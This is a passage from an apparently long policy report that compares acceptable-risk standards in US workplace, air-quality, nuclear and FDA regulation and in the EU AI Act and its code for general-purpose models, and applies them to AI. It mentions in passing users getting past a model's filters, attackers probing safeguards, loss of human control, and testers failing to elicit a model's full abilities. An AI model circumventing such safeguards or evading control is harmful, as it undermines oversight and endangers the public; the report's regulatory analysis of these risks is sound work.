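| Benzene, 1987 | 10 to 1 parts per million | 95 | 10 |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 101–351 | 10–45 |

Even the new limits left risks well above one in 1,000. OSHA could not go lower because the Act requires it to reduce toxic exposures only "to the extent feasible". In 1981 the Supreme Court held that "feasible" meant capable of being done and did not require OSHA to compare costs with benefits. An industry can therefore use the one-in-a-thousand figure to judge when OSHA has grounds to act, but how far OSHA lowers the limit depends largely on the available technology and the industry's finances.

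Published exposure limits give employers predictability because they can measure the air to find out whether they comply. The limits have also been quite stable, partly because OSHA struggles to gather the evidence it needs to change them. In 1989 it tried to set limits for 428 substances in a single rule, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many limits still date from the early 1970s, and workers were left with limits that OSHA itself had considered too weak.

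### Air quality and the "margin of safety"

The Clean Air Act led to numerical limits much sooner because Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a deadline. The EPA issued its first national limits for common pollutants in April 1971, four months after the law passed. The Act requires limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". For pollutants such as ozone, scientists have not found a level that is harmless to everyone, so any limit above zero leaves some risk.

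In 1997 the EPA set a new ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. The EPA said it did not choose 0.07 because the harms at lower levels were less certain and tended to be temporary, no member of its scientific advisory panel had supported a limit below 0.08, and 0.07 was closer to the peak levels that occur naturally. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that, despite these reasons, the EPA had no clear principle for deciding how much harm was too much.

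The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that holding in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). It held that "requisite" meant neither more nor less strict than necessary, and that this gave the EPA enough guidance to satisfy the constitutional limit on delegation. It did not require Congress or the EPA to specify an acceptable number of illnesses. The Court also held that the EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits. It rejected industry groups' argument that words such as "adequate margin" left room for cost, reasoning that Congress would have granted such an important power clearly. The D.C. Circuit had reached the same conclusion about cost in a 1980 case on lead pollution. The ozone dispute then returned to that court, which upheld the 0.08 limit in 2002 as a reasoned decision.

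The EPA must review its air-quality limits every five years. Under the same statutory wording, it lowered the ozone limit to 0.075 parts per million in 2008 and to 0.070 in 2015. States write plans for meeting the national limits and issue permits that set specific requirements for factories and power plants, so companies do not have to guess what an "adequate margin of safety" is. A company can plan around its permit, though it may face stricter requirements after the next review.

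Small differences in a statute's wording can determine whether regulators consider cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost under a provision requiring it to regulate power plants' toxic emissions if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". An AI statute that requires "adequate" safeguards and does not mention cost would invite a dispute over whether to follow *Michigan* or the nuclear and air-quality decisions. If a court followed the nuclear and air-quality decisions, a developer could not defend a missing safeguard by showing that it was too expensive.

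### Applying the comparison to AI

All three agencies had evidence that an AI regulator lacks. OSHA could compare leukaemia deaths among workers who had breathed different amounts of benzene. The EPA had air monitors, health records and experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone. Nuclear engineers could eventually combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. An AI regulator has no comparable series of past AI catastrophes to study and no agreed unit of exposure. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies' risk management relied on loosely defined conditions and responses, whereas regulators in older industries commonly defined acceptable risk themselves.

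The first two decades of nuclear regulation are the closest precedent, since the regulator then had to judge safety without a reliable estimate of risk. An AI regulator could borrow its method of making pessimistic assumptions, for example that a user gets past a model's filter, and ask whether the developer's other safeguards would still prevent serious harm. But a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits the worst possible release. Nobody can set a similar limit on what people might do with a capable model. Filters also face attackers who look for weaknesses, unlike a pump that wears out. Even for reactors, the NRC's advisory committee warned in 1980 that sabotage was one reason very low accident rates were hard to demonstrate.

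When evidence is this poor, the burden of proof may decide the case. Suppose experts' estimates of the annual chance that a new model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack range from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A regulator in OSHA's position would struggle to prove that the risk was significant, so the developer could release the model. If the developer had to prove adequate protection first, as a nuclear utility must, it would struggle too, and the regulator could block the release. Better evidence would make the burden of proof matter less, but a legislature that acts before that evidence exists has to choose which side loses when neither can prove its case.

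Some of the older procedures could work without precise risk estimates. An AI regulator could translate "adequate" into specific requirements before it penalised anyone, as the EPA and the states do, though it would need to revise them more often than every five years. It could also explain in writing why it wanted new safeguards on a model already in use, as the NRC must for a backfit. The developer could add those safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot add safeguards to those copies.

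## FDA approval: what "safe and effective" requires and how predictable it is

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. If the evidence is too thin to show both, the FDA must refuse approval. Congress set up this system of premarket approval in 1938 and told the agency to refuse any drug if it had "insufficient information" about the drug's safety, as the Supreme Court recounted in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The law clearly places the burden of proof on the company, but it is much less clear about how much proof is enough.

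### The legal tests

In 1962 Congress added a requirement that companies show "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The definition specifies the kind of study required, but not how large the benefit must be. For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. Since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial if other evidence confirms the result.

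Medical devices came under the FDA's control in 1976, after several well-publicised failures. For a high-risk device such as a pacemaker, the company must give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, explained that the FDA accepts a wider range of studies for devices than for drugs, including some without matched control groups. Devices vary so much, from pacemakers to breast implants, that the agency has not managed to write a single set of instructions for all of them.

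| Product | Legal test | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Safe, with "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | Randomised trials, typically after two earlier phases |
| High-risk device | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | Clinical studies of varying design, plus engineering tests |
| Device similar to one already sold | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | Comparison with the earlier device |
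| New tobacco product, including most e-cigarettes | "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" | Well-controlled studies or other "valid scientific evidence" |

Every effective drug has side effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. In 2012 Congress required the FDA to use a structured framework for this judgment. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, what benefits and harms appeared in the trials, and whether warnings or restrictions could limit the harms. A risk of heart damage may be tolerable in a drug that prolongs the lives of cancer patients but not in a headache pill. The framework has no formula for weighing benefits against harms, so two reviewers can agree about every trial result and still disagree about approval.

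With most drugs, the patients who bear the risk also stand to benefit. E-cigarettes, however, may help adult smokers quit, but their flavours attract teenagers who have never smoked. AI models are like e-cigarettes in this respect, since a model that is useful to millions may also help an attacker harm people who never used it.

### From the laboratory to the market

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and usually in animals. It then notifies the FDA that it wants to begin human trials, and may start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*, for example because the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA must justify a hold in writing. The 30-day limit gives companies a firm date, though not always in practice. *Patients and Families First*, a Senate HELP Committee paper that draws on interviews and comments from companies,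 patient groups and the FDA itself, reports that officials have urged some companies on day 29, with little explanation, to withdraw their plans.

Drug trials usually have three phases. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a January 2026 paper from NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, gives their typical sizes. Phase 1 tests safety in 15 to 30 people. Phase 2 explores whether the drug works, and at what dose, in 50 to 100 patients. In Phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds of patients or more to the drug or a comparison treatment.

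The company can meet FDA staff during development, most importantly after Phase 2, before it pays for the largest trials. It can also ask the agency to agree in writing to a trial's design through a *special protocol assessment*. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or officials identify a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug. Closer contact seems to save time. Stern and co-authors (2022) found that the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives promising drugs more intensive advice, shortened clinical development by 23 percent.

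After the trials, the company submits an application with the results, a proposed label and a detailed account of how it will make the drug, including the solvents. Specialists review each part and may ask for more information. A weakness in any part can block approval, even one outside the company's direct control. *Xspray's Dasynoc approval bid foiled again by FDA's manufacturer concerns* (Kansteiner, August 2026) reports that the FDA rejected Xspray's leukaemia drug over concerns about a contract manufacturer, less than a year after its previous rejection.

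The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug, but the agency works to targets it negotiates with industry every five years. For most new drugs the target is ten months, or six for priority cases, counted from the end of a 60-day initial check. In return, companies pay fees, which supplied $3.3 billion of the FDA's funding in 2024, compared with $3.6 billion from Congress. The targets make the date of a decision fairly predictable, but not whether the FDA will approve the drug.

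For some products the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow their advice. Stern studied how more than 1,500 committee members voted at 110 meetings on new products. Members with financial conflicts of interest were 18 percent more likely to support a new device, but no more likely to support a new drug. The difference for devices came from votes for competitors' products, perhaps because the approval of one device can make it easier for the next to be approved.

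The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a *complete response letter*, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. The company can correct them and apply again, appeal, or give up. After approval, the company and the agency continue to watch for side effects too rare or too slow to appear in the trials.

For serious diseases, the FDA can grant *accelerated approval* based on an indirect measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, if that measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must confirm the benefit in a later study. Some companies were slow to do so, and the FDA found it difficult to withdraw drugs that failed, so Congress revised the scheme in 2022. Parts of the agency still interpret "reasonably likely" differently, and NSCEB wants Congress to require a uniform definition.

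### The 510(k) route

Most medical devices avoid full premarket approval. Under the *510(k)* route, a company shows that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale. By some measures, more than 85 percent of devices reach the market this way, according to *IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices*.

The comparison lets a company examine the earlier device and design its tests accordingly, instead of guessing what would amount to "reasonable assurance". The process is also supposed to be quick, but *Unintended consequences of the potential phase-out of gamma irradiation* contrasts the 90-day target with a sterilisation company's report that full clearance took nine months. Accredited outside reviewers make the initial assessment for some of these devices.

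The value of comparing a new device with an earlier one depends on the earlier device. If the FDA cleared that device without a clinical trial, the new one may reach the market without a trial too. A long series of small changes can also produce a device very different from the first. Congress intended this route for moderate-risk products such as hearing aids, and Stern noted criticism that the FDA had used it too freely, including for some high-risk devices.

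Companies also cannot easily predict when the FDA will move a type of device to lighter review. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, cited industry complaints that these decisions are "unpredictable" and often follow long delays. The FDA relaxed its requirements for contact lenses in 1994. The process took nearly a decade, largely because the agency relied on manufacturers' confidential data.

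### Review times and the cost of going first

A company that has finished Phase 3 trials still faces considerable doubt about whether the FDA will approve its drug. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually. For drugs approved only after resubmission, the median delay was 435 days. Common problems included uncertainty about the right dose and trials that measured the wrong outcome. These rates do not measure unpredictability directly, since a company may knowingly submit a weak application.

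Stern found stronger evidence about uncertainty by comparing the first device in a category with later ones, in a study of 847 high-risk devices over three decades from 1977. After adjusting for differences between companies, medical specialties and years, the study found that the first device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer under review than the first competitor to apply after the FDA had approved it. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found that the first drug in a market tended to get through review slightly faster than the second.

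Stern found that the first heart device in a new FDA category took at least five months longer even when the agency had already approved similar technology. This suggests that the delay was not caused by reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Stern could test this because the FDA sometimes creates a new category for a modified version of a familiar product. For example, the FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned models into new categories.

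Stern concluded that the delay came mainly from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. The FDA sometimes resolves this uncertainty by publishing guidance that sets out the tests and criteria for a type of device. Average approval times fell after it published such guidance for four groups of heart devices between 2008 and 2010.

| Type of device | Months to approval before guidance | Months after guidance | Devices in comparison |
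|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents in blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Overall, Stern estimated that guidance shortened approval by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. But only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidance. The FDA also published it when reviewers already had experience with each type of device, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. These figures measure only how long approval took, not whether guidance changed a device's chance of approval.

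The pattern fits Kaplow's theory that a rule becomes worth writing when the same situation recurs. By the time the FDA published criteria for drug-eluting stents, which release medicine to keep an artery open, it had received five applications and approved four. The first companies to make a new kind of device had to apply to find out what the FDA would require. Acorn Cardiovascular, for example, believed in 2002 that its device for enlarged hearts was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

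Small companies seem to avoid this risk. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of Stern's study, reports that they are less likely to be first into a new device market. In the earlier version, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among later ones, depending on the definition.

### Rejection letters and disputed advice

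Until recently, outsiders usually learned why the FDA had rejected a drug only from the company, which had a strong incentive to present the decision favourably. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 complete response letters for drugs it later approved, and then began releasing letters about unapproved drugs. Other companies could in principle use them as precedents. NSCEB complained that the FDA redacts the letters so heavily that they alarm investors while developers learn little from them. It recommended a standard format stating what the company submitted, why that was insufficient, what the FDA requires, and the scientific reason.

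The FDA has not disclosed complete response letters consistently. On November 12, 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the disclosures appeared to have stopped. However, Hobbs (2026) reported in *Watchdog Wednesday* that by early December the FDA had posted two prominent letters it had sent in November.

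One went to Summit Therapeutics, which wanted to sell a lung cancer drug called ivonescimab. Summit said that the FDA had demanded a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, and pointed out that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. The company had announced in May 2025 that the FDA considered such an improvement necessary, so it knew about the requirement well before the decision, although Hobbs took its account of the decision to imply that the agency had changed what it required. Summit may still have a good argument that the requirement is too strict.

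The other letter was the FDA's second rejection of Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency had first rejected it in July 2025 for lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness, and Capricor said at the time that the review had been going well. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that after the second rejection, the company disputed the agency's account of events and its chief executive promised to pursue every available path. A published letter gives the FDA's reasons, but readers cannot verify what officials said in earlier meetings unless both sides release the records.

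In November 2025 the FDA rejected Biohaven's troriluzole, a drug for a rare disease that impairs movement, citing weaknesses in a study that compared treated patients with records of untreated ones. The agency accepted a new submission for review in October 2026. Alvarado (2026), in *Biohaven’s previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review*, described the drug as one of several that previous FDA leaders had turned down. The FDA may still reject it again, and new evidence could justify a different decision. But if new leaders reach a different decision on much the same evidence, a company's chances of approval depend partly on when it applies.

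Marty Makary, a former head of the FDA, announced some policies in journal articles. Kyle Diamantas, another FDA official, has backed away from them, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Liu reported that a fast review programme Makary launched has also ended. Companies that based plans on the policies or the programme had little legal protection, because an agency can abandon an informal policy much more easily than a regulation.

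### *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*

A company that believes the FDA has broken a promise can sue, but the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on e-cigarettes shows how hard it is to win. Under a 2009 statute, nobody may sell a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh the chance that users will quit against the chance that non-users will start. In 2016 it extended the statute to e-cigarettes, which made most of those on the market illegal. It delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could apply, and a court set the application deadline at September 9, 2020.

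In the meantime, the FDA tried to explain what it wanted. At a public meeting in 2018, it told manufacturers it required no specific studies. In guidance the following year, it said they need not run long-term studies and could rely on other valid evidence, though it called literature reviews a "less robust" form of support. It let them choose which products to compare with their own if they explained the choice. In 2020 it said it would focus enforcement on flavoured cartridges and also cover other products likely to attract minors. It also urged manufacturers to submit marketing plans showing how they would keep their products from young people, and called these plans "critical" in a proposed rule.

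More than 500 companies submitted applications for over 6.5 million products. Two of them, Triton and Vapetasia, made bottled e-cigarette liquids in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They submitted marketing plans and a literature review. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether flavours helped smokers quit. Vapetasia added a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking, but the FDA found the survey was not adequately tied to the company's own products.

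In July 2021, after the applications had been submitted, the FDA wrote in an internal memorandum that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed the same users over time. A second memorandum in August allowed other strong evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency then rejected both companies' applications because the companies had not reliably shown that their flavours benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. It had not read their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency". In this first wave, it denied 320 applicants approval for about 1.2 million products. In October, after the denials, it adopted its final rule on what applications must contain.

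The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies and accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo" (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). Other appeals courts had sided with the agency. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment.

Justice Alito's opinion applied the test for changes of policy from the Court's 2009 case on broadcast swearing. The Court found that the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence, because it had never promised to accept any particular alternative to a trial and had warned that alternatives must be rigorous. The companies argued that officials had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" test, but the FDA denied relying on the memorandum, and the Court presumed that the agency had acted properly because there was no strong evidence of bad faith.

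The FDA had also never said outright that companies must compare their flavours with tobacco. The Court nevertheless called that requirement a natural consequence of the earlier guidance, which had stressed comparisons and the appeal of sweet flavours to the young. The companies' own applications contained such comparisons, which suggested that they had understood the requirement. The FDA had not promised to spare products without cartridges either. Even if its focus had shifted, it had a good reason, because teenagers had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposable devices.

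The FDA no longer disputed that it had been wrong to ignore the marketing plans after calling them critical, but it argued that the mistake was harmless because it had read similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had been too strict about when such an error can be harmless, and sent the question back to that court.

The justices disagreed about the FDA's conduct. Alito described an agency that was "feeling its way toward a final stance" and could not or would not say exactly what it wanted. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, thought the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility and that they should have expected to need rigorous evidence.

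Hall wrote in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* that the ruling gives a clearer answer to companies that accuse the FDA of changing its position partway through. The answer is mostly discouraging for them, because an agency may work out its requirements while deciding individual applications, unless a statute says otherwise, and need not publish guidance first. The FDA conceded an error only on the point where it had spoken plainly. An agency that worries about lawsuits may conclude that vague guidance is safer, although it helps applicants least.

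The Court did not decide whether the FDA had denied the companies constitutional fair notice, whether the statutory test was too vague, or whether the agency should have made a binding rule before judging applications. It also assumed, without deciding, that the limits on an agency changing its position apply to nonbinding guidance.

### Where predictability comes from

The Senate HELP Committee heard complaints of a "reviewer lottery", in which a company's prospects depend on which few officials handle its application. A company that disagrees with them often has to give in or pursue a slow and expensive appeal. But people who spoke to the committee repeatedly praised the FDA's cancer centre as predictable and flexible. The committee did not measure how often reviewers disagree, and companies are more likely to remember reviewers who turned them down. Still, the cancer centre applies the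 same statutory wording as other drug reviewers, so vague wording alone cannot explain the difference.

Experience probably explains part of it. Cancer reviewers see many applications and handled most of the approved drugs for rare diseases, while other divisions have had much less practice with small groups of patients. Similarly, a device maker can best predict the FDA's view when its device follows an earlier product or published criteria. A written agreement on a trial's design can help even the first company in a field, because it settles what the evidence should look like before the company pays for it. The agreement does not settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because the FDA can judge that only once the results are in.

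An AI agency could easily copy fixed deadlines and standard application forms, but it would need longer to build experience because it would review only a few advanced models a year. If each model brought new abilities, developers could repeatedly be in the position of the first company in a device category.

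## Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, most companies decide for themselves whether an AI product is safe enough to sell. They have a legal duty to judge the risk, and authorities can later disagree with them, but unlike drug makers in the United States, they do not need an agency's approval first. For *high-risk systems*, such as software used in hiring, education or policing, the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. For the most capable *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks, a voluntary code of practice sets a similar test.

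### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 applies to the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against the risks it finds. Those measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

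The provider must make this judgment for each hazard and for the system as a whole. One serious hazard is therefore unacceptable even if the average risk is low, and many small hazards can also add up to an unacceptable total. The article requires the provider to start by removing or reducing risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", so the provider cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead of making a feasible change to the software. The provider then adds controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives information and sometimes training to the organisations that will use the system.

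Other paragraphs soften these demands. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the provider's measures should strike "an appropriate balance". Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act does not specify the numbers, so the provider has to commit to its own.

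In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) analysed an early draft and described Article 9 as a backup for the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The drafters assumed that some risk would remain after a provider met these requirements, so a provider can meet them all and still break the law if the remaining risk is too high.

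### Who makes the judgment

Article 9 does not specify who must find the risk acceptable, but in practice the provider decides first. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies and puts it on the market.

A *notified body* is a private organisation that an EU state designates to check products against EU law. Notified bodies check AI systems mainly in two situations. One is when the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do. The other is when a system identifies or categorises people by their faces or other physical traits and the provider has not fully applied the relevant technical standards. Notified bodies have sometimes failed badly in other industries, so a check by one does not guarantee a sound judgment.

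National authorities can investigate a system after it goes on sale and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. They can act even against a system that meets the Act's requirements if it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The authority may differ by sector. For example, a separate body may check high-risk systems used by banks or the police (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A provider that disagrees with an authority can go to court. Until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules on what "acceptable" means, authorities in different countries may read the word differently.

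### The objection to "as far as possible"

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can nearly always add one more safeguard.

Their main evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international technical standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. Manufacturers then had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". A group representing notified bodies reported that the change had left it unclear when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers who still wanted to consider cost to do so in a separate document.

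Assessors of medical devices came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI assessors to do the same, and thought the phrase was nearly circular. The Commission's definition left unclear whether technical standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. If the phrase just meant good industry practice, the largest companies would in effect set the legal minimum. Google had recently said that, because of competition from OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

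Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, based on negligence law. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much less useful they would have made the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour would prevent most road deaths but defeat the purpose of driving. The test can require more caution as well as less, because a system's dangers may outweigh its benefits even after its provider has done everything technically possible.

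Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged serious objections. Judges find such trade-offs hard, and under the Act a software company would have to make them before sale, with a financial interest in the cheaper answer. The phrase "as far as possible" at least discourages companies from doing too little. They replied that somebody applying the strict phrase still makes a value judgment about where to stop, but explains it less. They wanted companies to resolve doubts in favour of caution, and regulators and affected groups to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

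The final Act took some of its wording from the European Parliament's amendments, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino had supported.

| Question | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must residual risk be? | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| How far must design reduce it? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
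| Must outsiders take part? | No | Experts and stakeholders, when relevant | No |

The legislators dropped "as far as possible" but did not put "reasonably" in front of "judged". A court could infer that they meant to leave cost out of the judgment. It could also decide that "reasonably" was unnecessary, since Article 9 already covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be practicable only if courts read it together with such limits. The US Supreme Court read "feasible" in workplace safety law to exclude any comparison of costs and benefits, which shows how strictly a court might read the word on its own.

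### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law has long required companies to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a test that falls between doing everything possible and simply balancing costs against benefits. A company may refuse a safeguard only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An English court set out the test in 1949, in a case about a coal mine. Some regulators require a greater disproportion as the danger grows, so a company must spend more per unit of risk reduction when many lives are at stake. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested this test as a compromise, partly because AI may carry small chances of very grave harm.

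Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposed reading the final text using ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). ALARP divides risks into those that are never allowed, those that are tolerable if reduced far enough, and those too small to need action. Teichmann matched these to the AI systems the Act bans, the high-risk systems it regulates, and the minimal-risk systems it leaves alone. On this reading, a provider of a high-risk system must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor or why the system's safeguards and benefits outweigh it.

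Teichmann also expected the required level of safety to rise over time. If nobody knows how to remove a bias from a system today, a provider may be able to justify leaving it in. Once other companies have a practical remedy, the same bias would no longer be acceptable. This gives companies a reason to follow safety research, but they also cannot treat a past judgment that a risk was acceptable as permanent.

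The proposal fits the parts of Article 9 that mention balance and reasonable mitigation. It fits the phrase "technically feasible" less well, because a safeguard can be feasible and still cost far more than it is worth. Teichmann also equated "as far as possible", which remains elsewhere in the Act, with ALARP. The Commission rejected that equation for medical devices in 2010, so a provider can reasonably argue for Teichmann's reading but cannot treat it as settled.

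### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for employers. Tests suggest it will wrongly reject 1,000 qualified people a year. The company has three ways to improve the design, and it values each wrongful rejection it prevents at €2,000. These figures are invented.

| Change to the software | Annual cost | Wrongful rejections prevented | Value of preventing them | Cost divided by value |
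|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop penalising career breaks | €50,000 | 400 | €800,000 | 0.06 |
| Retrain on more foreign qualifications | €600,000 | 200 | €400,000 | 1.5 |
| Build a separate model for every occupation and country | €5 million | 50 | €100,000 | 50 |

If the company had to reduce risk as far as possible regardless of cost, it would have to make all three changes, and 350 wrongful rejections would remain. If it only had to make changes that were worth their cost, it would only have to stop penalising career breaks, and 600 would remain. Under ALARP it would probably have to retrain the software as well, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to build the separate models, which would cost 50 times what they were worth, so 400 wrongful rejections would remain.

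The answer under ALARP is clear here because the ratios are so far apart, but it would be much less clear if a change cost eight times its value. It also depends on the company's choice to count a wrongful rejection as a loss of €2,000. If the loss were €10,000, the separate models would cost only ten times their value, and a regulator might well demand them. The Act does not specify what a lost job opportunity is worth or who should decide.

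The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose women make up half of the qualified applicants but 300 of the 400 who are still wrongly rejected. Teichmann thought residual bias that produced systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable, because it would conflict with a fundamental right. The company could then hardly defend the result by showing that a remedy was expensive. If no remedy existed, it might have to withdraw the product.

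The company might reply that human recruiters do worse, wrongly rejecting 900 qualified people from the same pool. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought such benefits should count, since a system that reduces bias in hiring could be valuable even though hiring is a high-stakes use. But Article 9 does not mention benefits, whereas the EU's medical device rules expressly refer to the balance of benefit and risk. Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may rely on a system's benefits under Article 9.

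No notified body would examine any of this before the software went on sale. The company would record its reasoning in its technical documentation, and an authority might not read it until someone complained.

### Technical standards and the delay

Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more predictable, because a provider that follows them is presumed to conform. A provider can still comply in another way, but it then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

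In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk AI, including one on risk management, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach formal public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, not how much risk is acceptable. If the standards are late or fail to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, which create the same presumption of conformity.

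The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were missing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 made the length of the delay depend on when technical standards and the organisations that would check compliance were ready. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the final amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2, 2027, a company that sells software for ranking applicants has no duty under Article 9, and no authority or court can rule on what the article requires.

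Even finished technical standards may not settle how much risk is acceptable. One general standard has to cover hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, so it is more likely to describe how a provider should choose and justify a limit than to set one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubted that standards bodies should make such choices. These bodies draw their members mostly from industry, have little experience of human rights, and give little opportunity to civil society groups, many of which cannot afford to take part.

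### How the Code of Practice defines acceptable risk

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and mitigate such risks, but the Act does not say how far they must go. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show this by other means.

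The Code's chapter on safety and security requires each developer to write a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must always cover four risks: loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so that the developer plans for the next level of danger before the model reaches it. These tiers resemble the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

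The developer must then apply its criteria with a *safety margin*. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after testing, that testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or that users will get around its safeguards. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it answers 60 percent of a set of expert questions about making pathogens. It might choose a margin of 15 percentage points, treat any model that scores 45 percent or more as dangerous, and apply the safeguards for that tier.

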